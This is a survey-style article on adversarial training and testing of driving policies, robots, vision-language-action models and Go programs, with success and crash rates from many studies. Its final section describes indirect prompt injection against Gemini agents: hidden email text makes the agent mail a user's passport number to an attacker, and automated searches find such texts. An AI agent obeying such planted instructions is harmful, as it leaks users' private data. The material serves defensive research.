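P*(Y | X) = (1/Z) · P(Y | X) · exp(−J(Y)/τ)

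where J(Y) is the driver's return when it meets path Y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly the adversary favours damaging paths over ordinary ones.

Suppose an ordinary path is ten times as likely as a damaging one in ordinary traffic, and the driver's return is 50 with the ordinary path and 30 with the damaging one. The adversary picks the damaging path about 0.7 times as often as the ordinary one when τ = 10, and more than five times as often when τ = 5.

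Calculating Z would require the driver's return for every possible path, so ADV-0 instead samples a limited number of paths and estimates the return for each from the driver's recent runs. It then pairs the paths and uses direct preference optimisation to make the path with the lower return in each pair more likely. Comparing the adversary with the original network in the loss keeps it from drifting too far from ordinary traffic. The driver then trains against the updated adversary, and the cycle repeats.

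Like CAT, ADV-0 uses runs recorded before the attack existed to estimate how damaging an attack path would be. ADV-0 checked these estimates against 12,800 full simulations in which the driver could react. The estimates correctly identified the more damaging of two paths 80% of the time. The driver's average return was 29.9 under attacks chosen with the estimates and 27.6 under attacks chosen by full simulation, so using the estimates weakens the adversary only slightly.

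Counting more than collisions in the estimate also seems to help. The trained drivers crashed in 27.0% of test scenes on average when the estimate counted only collisions, compared with 24.0% for the full version. Training took 5.9 hours, compared with 4.0 for CAT on the same hardware.

Training on the most destructive attacks did not produce the best driver. Against a learned driver, rule-based attacks caused a crash in 69.6% of scenes and ADV-0's in 40.7%, yet training on the rule-based attacks produced a worse driver than training on ADV-0's. A moderate temperature also gave better results than one close to zero, where the adversary always chose the most damaging path, or a high one, where the choice was nearly random. The weaker result at high temperature is evidence that the benefit of adversarial training doesn't come only from more varied traffic.

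### What the lower bound assumes

The ADV-0 paper also gives a mathematical link between training and real traffic. For a driving policy π, it states that

J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversarial) − [ γV√2 / (1 − γ) ] · √D

J is the expected return in each kind of traffic, and V is the largest possible return. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the adversary's choice of paths differs from the original traffic network's. The formula implies that a driver that does well against an adversary close to ordinary traffic can't do much worse in real traffic.

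The proof assumes that the original network models real traffic accurately, which the researchers call a strong assumption. If drivers do things that the network never generates, the bound doesn't cover them. The researchers also apply the bound to rare real events that are only near the network's distribution, but it would then need a further penalty for the distance between those events and the distribution.

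The penalty is also very large. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor in brackets is about 140V. If the adversary only raises the frequency of one manoeuvre from 10% to 20%, D is 0.044. The penalty is then about 30 times the largest possible return, so any driver would satisfy the bound, including one that crashes in every scene.

ADV-0 presents the formula as a reason for keeping the adversary close to ordinary traffic. Its algorithm doesn't optimise the formula directly, so the case for ADV-0 depends on its experiments.

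### Tests in traffic from other generators

The ADV-0 experiments address the main weakness of CAT's evaluation by testing each driver in traffic from several generators. The table shows crash rates averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five training runs for each.

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained on rule-based attacks | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
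|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 28.9% |

Driving policies trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every kind of traffic tested, including traffic that ADV-0 didn't generate. In log replay, they completed 74.2% of their routes, compared with 69.2% for policies trained on recorded traffic.

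According to the paper, other methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones, but the averages don't show this. In CAT's traffic, drivers trained with CAT crashed slightly more often than drivers trained on rule-based attacks, while in rule-based traffic the CAT drivers did better. This makes it less likely that CAT's original result came mainly from testing with a familiar generator. However, all five generators alter recorded scenes from the same dataset, and SAGE and ADV-0 come from overlapping teams, so the tests are not fully independent.

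The benefit also varied between learning algorithms, which the averages don't show. With GRPO, an algorithm that learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, ADV-0 reduced the crash rate only from 18.0% to 17.7% in log replay and from 30.8% to 27.3% in ADV-0's adversarial traffic. With PPO, another common algorithm, the crash rate in adversarial traffic fell much further, from 42.0% to 27.0%.

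The researchers then selected unusually dangerous or rare scenes from the recordings, such as those with less than 0.4 seconds before a predicted collision. No adversary had altered these scenes. When the other cars could react, drivers trained on recorded traffic had a near miss in 89.5% of these scenes, compared with 83.0% for drivers trained with CAT and 63.5% for those trained with ADV-0.

The near-miss rate counts only close approaches that don't end in a collision, so it would also fall if near misses became crashes, and the paper's summary of this test gives no crash rate. However, the average smallest time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds with ADV-0, which suggests a real improvement. The ADV-0 drivers also changed their acceleration less abruptly, so the wider margins didn't come from constant hard braking.

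ADV-0 also helped two planners trained to imitate recorded driving. PlanTF, which scores several candidate paths, crashed in 26.3% of scenes after fine-tuning, down from 35.7%. The crash rate of SMART, which builds its path one movement at a time, fell from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both planners completed more of their routes, but they still did slightly worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that a planner that commits to a path for some time reacts more slowly to a sudden attack.

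### Practising on scenarios with a way out

Unavoidable crashes are poor training material, as the lava world showed. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignADV to generate avoidable hazards and choose which ones the driving policy should practise.

They count a scenario as solvable if a rule-based expert can complete at least 85% of the route without a collision. Like KING's expert, this expert knows where every other car will go, which a real driver doesn't. It brakes for threats in front or at the side and speeds up to escape a car approaching from behind, but it steers only to follow its lane, so a hazard that requires a swerve into the next lane counts as unsolvable.

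Before training the driving policy, Mei and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to make CAT's traffic network favour solvable paths. This raised the share of proposed paths that were solvable from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the hazards remained about as severe by that measure.

About 4% of all the original proposed paths were unsolvable. CAT picks the most dangerous of these, so the unsolvable share among the scenes a driver practises on could be much higher. A share of 4% seems too small to harm training much, but the paper doesn't report the share for those scenes.

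A second network estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scenario. Its inputs are the actions the policy would take in 149 standard situations and in 20 moments from an earlier run through that scenario. Training samples scenarios in proportion to their estimated chance of failure, so one with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. This favours the hardest scenarios, so it would waste a lot of training if many of them were unsolvable.

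The estimates are useful but imperfect. They were right 72.9% of the time in a test with fairly balanced classes. Among the tenth of cases that the network rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did fail. The best simple alternative, the driver's own lowest estimate of its future reward, reached 79.6%.

| Training method | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
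|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen by past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen by estimated success | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% |

Making the scenarios solvable lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by about 1 percentage point, less than the spread between training runs. Choosing scenarios by estimated success lowered it by another 3 points. Choosing them by the policy's past results did no better than choosing at random, perhaps because those results are out of date by the time the policy is trained on the scenario again.

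The full method also reached a crash rate below 16% after about 564,000 simulation steps, 40.6% fewer than the 950,000 CAT needed. This comparison excludes preparation. Training the network that estimates success first required many saved versions of other driving policies and their results, as well as two fully trained expert policies. A team that trains many drivers with the same estimator would still save computation, but a team that trains only one might use more overall.

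Mei and colleagues tested on 98 scenes, so the improvement over CAT in ordinary traffic amounts to about four fewer crashes. They don't say which generator made the adversarial test traffic.

### How large is the improvement?

The two newer studies used CAT as a baseline, so they also measured its effect again. Each cell shows the crash rate after training on recorded traffic, followed by the rate after training with CAT.

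| Study | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 19.9% → 13.4% | 43.3% → 28.2% |
| ADV-0 experiments, 2026 | 20.9% → 18.3% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| Mei and colleagues, 2026 | 18.7% → 16.0% | 40.3% → 35.8% |

All three studies found a benefit, but the later estimates are less than half as large as the original. The ADV-0 figures average over six learning algorithms, which could explain part of the difference. That doesn't explain the last row, because Mei and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and simulator as the original study, and similar numbers of scenes from the same dataset.

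Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so the later studies may understate CAT's effect, just as the first may overstate it. The two later teams also share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. They may also overstate the larger gains they report for ADV-0 and AlignADV, because they developed those methods.

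| Method | What changes during driver training | Source of adversarial test traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | The driver and the choice among fixed proposals | CAT | 19.9% → 13.4% | 72.9% → 72.5% |
| ADV-0 | The driver and the adversary's network | ADV-0, CAT, SAGE and rule-based attacks | 20.9% → 15.9% | 69.2% → 74.2% |
| AlignADV | The driver and the set of practice scenarios | Not stated | 18.7% → 11.8% | 73.7% → 79.3% |

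None of these methods made ordinary driving worse. Rule-based attacks lowered route completion by about 10 points in the CAT study but by only 1 point in the ADV-0 experiments, so the size of the drop probably depends on the rules used.

Even the best of these drivers is far from roadworthy, since it crashes in 11.8% of nine-second scenes, or about once per minute of driving. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the ego vehicle's recorded movements in their 100 test scenes, it never collided. The experiments therefore show that adversarial traffic improves a poor driver. A system that already drives well fails in much rarer situations, and an adversary that chooses among ordinary predicted paths may seldom produce them.

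The scenes also leave out many hazards. In CAT, only one car attacks at a time, and pedestrians and cyclists never attack. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* identifies attacks on camera images as a separate, unsolved problem, because they may require a renderer that provides gradients. A policy could learn to handle every dangerous cut-in and still crash because its detector missed the other car.

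## What does adversarial training cost a robot in ordinary operation?

Most robots rarely meet an adversary, so training against one is worthwhile only if the robot still does its normal job well. Training against harsh rule-based attacks made one driving policy complete less of its route, and adding images of one runway crossing to TaxiNet's training data made it steer worse overall. Experiments on other robots range from a small gain in ordinary performance to complete loss of the skill being trained. Much of the difference comes from what the adversary can change and by how much.

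### An adversary that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained one agent to move a simulated robot while a second agent learned to push it off balance. They reasoned that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is the same as an added force on the robot's feet. A robot that can handle many forces should therefore handle unfamiliar friction or weight.

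When the robot receives a reward of r for a step, the adversary receives −r. As in ADV-0, the two agents take turns training, and each stays fixed while the other learns.

If the adversary never changed, the robot might learn to resist only that adversary's pushes. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push the pole in the cart's direction of travel when the cart was moving fast. The cart then had to speed up to keep the pole from falling, which could take it out of bounds.

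The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table shows the reward of the best policy when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Simulated task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimming | 358 | 354 |
| Hopping | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walking | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Running improved by 7% and walking by 8%, and the other tasks changed by about 1% or less. The average reward over all 50 policies also rose on the four harder tasks, so the training did not visibly reduce performance here.

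The researchers then changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor without retraining the policies. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones. When both quantities changed at once, they also did better for most combinations in hopping and running. The paper gives these results only as graphs. The ordinary policies were trained without any disturbance, so the comparison doesn't show whether training with random pushes would have worked as well.

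### An adversary that misleads the robot

Later work alters the robot's observations rather than its body. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary replaces the robot's true state s with a nearby state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The robot chooses its action from ŝ, but the action takes effect in s.

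A robot can observe a push and correct for it, but if its observations are false, it may correct an error that doesn't exist. Pushes and false observations therefore require different policies. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy for accurate observations gets no reward when an adversary can make one state look like another. A random policy still gets some reward because its actions don't depend on its observations. They also prove that sometimes no single policy is best from every state.

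Their remedy is to limit how much the action can change when the observation changes slightly. If V is the expected return with accurate observations and Ṽ is the return under the worst adversary, then

largest value of (V − Ṽ) ≤ α · largest value of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound says something useful only if D stays below about 1%, because α is about 100 times the largest possible loss. In practice, the formula serves as a reason to add a penalty on changes of action to the training objective.

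The researchers compared this penalty with a direct version of adversarial training, which attacks the observations while the robot learns. Each cell gives the ordinary reward, followed by the reward under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopping | Walking | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attacks at half of the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
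| Attacks at every step | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| Penalty on changes of action | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Direct adversarial training destroyed the skill, and the robots did no better under attack. The penalty improved performance both in ordinary operation and under attack in all three tasks, although a second way of computing it slightly lowered the ordinary reward in walking.

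The test may have been unfair to the direct method. Its attack looked for observations that resembled low-value states, which the researchers say doesn't correctly identify harmful actions. They also kept the settings tuned for ordinary training, but chose the strength of the penalty from six values. The collapse shows that adversarial training on observations can fail badly, though a better-tuned version might do less damage. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) replaces the hand-designed attack with a learned adversary and trains the two agents alternately, as Pinto and colleagues did.

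### A robot that obeys gestures

The best-known evidence that adversarial training can worsen a robot's ordinary performance comes from *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021). For this paper, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognises gestures from camera images that switch the following on or off. A second network receives 541 laser distance readings and chooses one of seven movements.

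The researchers trained the gesture network with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most one or two of its 256 brightness levels. They then tested the robot in seven scenarios and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy, altered training images | Accuracy, ordinary validation images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
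| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The network in the last row had not become robust either. It classified only 32.5% of altered images correctly, while a network that always answered "idle" would get about 45% right, because that share of the images shows no command. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers, which probably left too few adjustable weights for the network to learn the harder task.

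For the laser network, they replaced small changes to an input with a broader safety rule: whatever the other readings show, the robot must not drive forward when something is within 20 cm of its front. The training objective is

average loss on the data + λ · average over the safety sets of the worst loss in each set

where λ sets the weight of the rule. An upper bound on the worst loss gives a guarantee for every reading in these sets.

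| Safety rule | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One reading under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One reading under 20 cm, others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

With seven scenarios, chance could explain the drop from seven to five but not the drop to zero. The network without a rule was unsafe in the worst case, as an altered laser scan made it choose to drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks could not make that mistake, but none of them could get through a narrow hallway.

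Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error affects one input while the network handles all nearby inputs correctly. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error is large on average under certain conditions and small elsewhere. They classify the misread gestures as transient because the misreadings were spread across the scenarios. The laser networks with the two weaker rules made conditional errors, which occurred only while the robot drove forward, in situations close to those the rules cover.

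In a closed loop, a tracker that requires several frames to agree could remove many transient errors, but it wouldn't help with conditional errors, which recur whenever the robot enters the same situation.

The theorem proves that the average loss is no higher inside the safety sets than outside them, assuming that the total training loss can't fall below the limit that training enforces inside the sets. This shows where the remaining errors lie, but the claim that the safety rule caused them depends on the experiments.

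### Larger networks and newer training methods

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three tasks to see whether better training would stop adversarial training from worsening a robot's performance in ordinary operation.

In the first task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. Each model drove 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most ordinarily trained models completed all their summer and winter runs without leaving the road. A larger network and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) performed best after adversarial training, but no model drove safely after training on the largest pixel changes. Adversarial training also hurt driving in autumn and at night, which the training data didn't include.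 Nobody attacked the car during these runs, so they don't measure how well the training protects against attacks.

The second task repeated the gesture experiment but retrained every layer. Some models also used adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The attack changed pixels by up to 8 levels.

| Network and training | Accuracy, new ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked validation images |
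|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, changes up to 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer, changes up to 8 and disturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The large transformer in the last row doesn't fit this conclusion well. Adversarial training made it much more robust and, if anything, slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Compared with the best ordinarily trained model, it was about 5 points less accurate on ordinary images and 89 points more accurate under attack.

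Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The small transformer misreads 5.9% of ordinary images and 99.2% of attacked ones, while the robust model misreads 11.1% of ordinary images and 10.3% of attacked ones. If these rates held in use, the robust model would make fewer errors overall when more than about 5.5% of images were attacked. Few robots face attacks that often, but an attacker needs only a few well-timed images to cause an accident. The robust model also fell just short of the 90% accuracy that earlier tests suggested the robot needs.

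### Robots that follow written instructions

Since 2024, much of this research has moved to vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to a robot's movements. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) was an early study of patches that make such a model choose the wrong movements. For these models too, *STRONG-VLA* (2026) argues for measuring completed tasks instead of the accuracy of single predictions.

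Adversarial patches can make a physical robot fail. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed 18 cm square placed in the workspace lowered the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The attacker may not need access to the robot's model. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimised a patch on one model and tested it in simulation on others. A model called Cosmos Policy completed 1 of 60 runs with this patch in view, and between 4 and 33 of 60 with patches from four other methods.

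Ordinary changes also cause failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the conditions in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and finds that changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting position does the most harm. Rewording the instruction does less harm, partly because the models rely on it less than expected.

An attack can look helpful when a model's ordinary success rate is low. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the model OpenVLA picked up a drinks can in only 10% of ordinary runs, and two attacks raised its success rate by 28 and 33 percentage points. The attacks probably disrupted a faulty behaviour the model already had. Studies that report only the change caused by an attack can therefore mislead.

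### Ordinary and perturbed success side by side

Some recent papers report defences with almost no loss of ordinary skill. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains a model to withstand changes to its inputs and actions, and tests it under 17 kinds of perturbation. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it, then fine-tuned the policy on those shapes. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) instead uses a detector that recognises attacks by checking whether the camera images agree with the robot's sensed position, and intervenes during the run.

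| Defence | Ordinary success, without → with | Perturbed success, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| *RobustVLA*, compared with the model π0 | 96.0% → 95.5% | 14.0% higher on average |
| Fine-tuning by Goel and colleagues, physical robot | 90%, preserved according to the paper | as low as 22.5% → up to 90% |
| Detector, spatial tasks | 78% → 79% | 0% → 64% |
| Detector, object tasks | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% |
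| Detector, goal tasks | 68% → 65% | 1% → 70% |
| Detector, long tasks | 53% → 55% | 7% → 42% |

The detector figures are for OpenVLA under one patch attack. Each group of tasks had 100 runs, so differences of two or three percentage points in ordinary success could be due to chance. The detector restored less of the robot's lost performance on long tasks, where the robot has more time to make an error it can't undo.

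The figures for altered shapes are the extremes that the researchers report. They fine-tuned on each difficult shape separately, so a robot that has learned to handle one awkward plug may still fail with another. By contrast, *RobustVLA* also reports better resistance to external forces, even though its training did not include them.

*CertVLA* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a run as certified only if the robot completes the task under its defence and every decision passes a consistency test. If each decision passed independently 99% of the time, only 37% of runs with 100 decisions would pass every test.

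### Where the cost comes from

One cause is limited capacity. An adversarially trained network has to give the right answer for a whole region around each training example instead of a single point. According to a theoretical result that Lechner and colleagues cite, fitting n examples smoothly takes at least n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. The gesture data has about 1,830 training images with 196,608 values each, so the minimum is roughly 360 million parameters. ResNet50 has 24 million and the large transformer has 304 million, which fits Lechner and colleagues' results. Pinto and colleagues needed only two layers of 64 units, probably because their robots observed at most 17 numbers instead of an image.

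Limited capacity can't fully explain the low accuracy. The widest network in the 2022 study had 5.7 million parameters, well above the roughly 1.5 million that the same formula gives for the laser data. Yet under the strictest safety rule, increasing the size from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy only from 51.8% to 53.9%. The rule may be too strict, or the method of bounding the worst loss may be too pessimistic.

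Training against too large a set of perturbations makes the robot overly cautious. The car in the worked example must brake by the time an obstacle is 17 m away. If an adversary can falsify the measured distance by 3 m, a safe policy has to brake at a reading of 20 m. With accurate readings, the car then stops 5 m from the obstacle instead of 2 m, which is a small drawback. If the adversary can falsify the distance by 30 m, the car has to brake at a reading of 47 m, and it would hardly move in town.

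Robots also learn caution from situations that no policy can handle, as in the lava world. Pinto and colleagues warn that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from completing its task, and that very large forces make learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the adversary can learn faster than the robot and push too hard too soon.

The simplest remedy is to limit the adversary. *LiRA* (2024) caps each disturbance at a preset size. *Taming the Adversary* scores disturbances by the total penalty they cause the robot divided by their total squared size. A push of size 1 that causes a penalty of 10 scores 10, while a push of size 2 that causes a penalty of 30 scores 7.5. Pushing harder therefore raises the adversary's score only if the penalty grows faster than the square of the push's size.

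Another remedy is to allow only semantic perturbations. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 quantities, such as the positions of objects, the camera and the light. If a change contradicts the instruction, such as by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the software moves the objects back just far enough to restore the relation.

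The search tests the robot four times in each environment and favours environments with a high failure rate, but gives no credit for those in which the robot always fails. It also favours environments that produce different internal activity in the model, so that the failures aren't all alike. The researchers then fine-tune the model on its shortest successful run in each difficult environment.

In simulated tests on three models, this improved robustness to unfamiliar adversarial environments more than data from random variation or from a search that only looked for failures. But the filter excludes some useful cases. If the robot succeeds 10% of the time in an environment, there is a 66% chance that it fails all four attempts and the filter excludes the environment.

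Zhao and colleagues also add 10% of the model's original training data so it doesn't forget its ordinary tasks. The hopping robot of Zhang, Chen and colleagues lost nearly all its skill even when half its training steps were free of attacks, so mixing in ordinary training isn't enough on its own. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) protect ordinary skill by retraining only the part of the model that processes images. The second also uses a copy of the original model as a guide.

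## Does the improvement hold when the adversary searches again?

A new search against a retrained system usually finds new failures, although finding them sometimes takes the attacker more effort. The clearest evidence comes from programs that play the board game Go, where a lost game is a system-level failure and games are easy to simulate. Further evidence comes from language-model agents, which read web pages or email and act through software tools.

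### Why old counterexamples can't answer the question

Old counterexamples, like the KING scenarios, favour any retrained system because testers collected them from an earlier version's failures. If the developers retrain on the collection itself, the score is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the model may learn to handle those cases and little else. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against language-model agents, describes a good score on a fixed set as robustness to "a frozen distribution".

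A fair test runs a new search against the retrained system, using a method the developers did not use in training. CAT's evaluation ran a new search against each driving policy, but it used the same generator that produced the training traffic.

The tester should also state how many attempts the attacker was allowed, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts and 55% in 800.

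### What 3,000 passed tests show

If a system fails each independent random test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%.

This limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a car fails in one in a million of those conditions. Then 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of including a failing condition. Ordinary drivers will rarely meet one either, but an attacker who can find and recreate such a condition can make the car fail every time.

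Each adversarial search counts as one test, however many simulated runs it contains. If three independent searches fail, the chance that a fourth succeeds could still be as high as 63%. Getting that upper limit below 10% takes 29 failed searches, and the limit applies only to searches with the same method and budget.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. Its strength depends on the number of visits, or search steps, it makes before each move. The game is a closed loop because every move changes the position the program evaluates next.

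*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo used no search and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges. In the main attack, the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. An amateur can prevent this by capturing the small group first. Human experts have copied the attack by hand to beat several superhuman programs.

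Extra search helps KataGo less than one might expect. At 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

### Three repairs and the adversaries that followed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developer had introduced one of these defences in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

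For another defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
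|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
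| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the computation used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The 467% is high because the researchers trained the transformer for a relatively short time. Adapting the existing adversary to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

The KataGo version trained on hand-written positions defended well against the original adversary, but a modified cyclic attack still beat it. It also lost to a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added both attacks to the training data in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary beat the version from that May.

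That last adversary took little compute to make because it started from one trained in 2023. Only about 290 of its 3,671 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) went into adapting it. KataGo had used 41,511 GPU-days by then, so the adaptation took about 0.7% as much compute.

After the nine rounds of training, the program usually lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions, and it learned another cyclic attack. After 500 GPU-days, it was winning over 60% of games against the program using 256 visits, which was sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

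But more search made a much larger difference for this defended program. The separate adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The adversary from the ninth round won 59% at 4,096 visits, but it took 7,337 GPU-days to train. The original adversary had needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of games against the undefended program. Repeated rounds therefore more than tripled the compute the attacker used, and it still won less often.

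The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness.

In all these tests, the adversary could query a copy of the defended network while choosing its moves. That is realistic for open-source software but not for a program its owner keeps private. The separate adversary won 13% of games without search of its own.

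Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's 2024 program, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. Those positions came from the original attack, so the result doesn't show how the program would fare against a new search.

### Agents that act on what they read

A language-model agent may read a customer's mail, search the web and send messages during one task. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the agent follows them, it may forward private data or delete files. Sending the data is a system-level failure, unlike a strange sentence in the agent's reply, which would be a component-level error.

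*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and retrained its Gemini models. In a typical test, the conversation contains an invented passport number, and the user asks for a summary of the latest email. To succeed, the attack must make Gemini call the function that sends mail, not just write the call out as text. The message must contain the right passport number and be addressed to the attacker.

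The researchers used three automated search methods to write the malicious text. In the first, one language model proposes a text and another suggests improvements. The second adds random fragments and keeps those that raise the chance of success. The third, TAP, explores a branching tree of rewrites and uses only Gemini's output. The resulting text had to work across many conversations that the search hadn't used. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, producing a successful text cost less than $10.

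Google DeepMind used successful attacks to generate thousands more, paired each with a safe response, and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. It also used reinforcement learning. The training covered attacks through email but not through the calendar.

On 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. New searches against Gemini 2.5 gave different results.

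| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Two language models | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Random fragments | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

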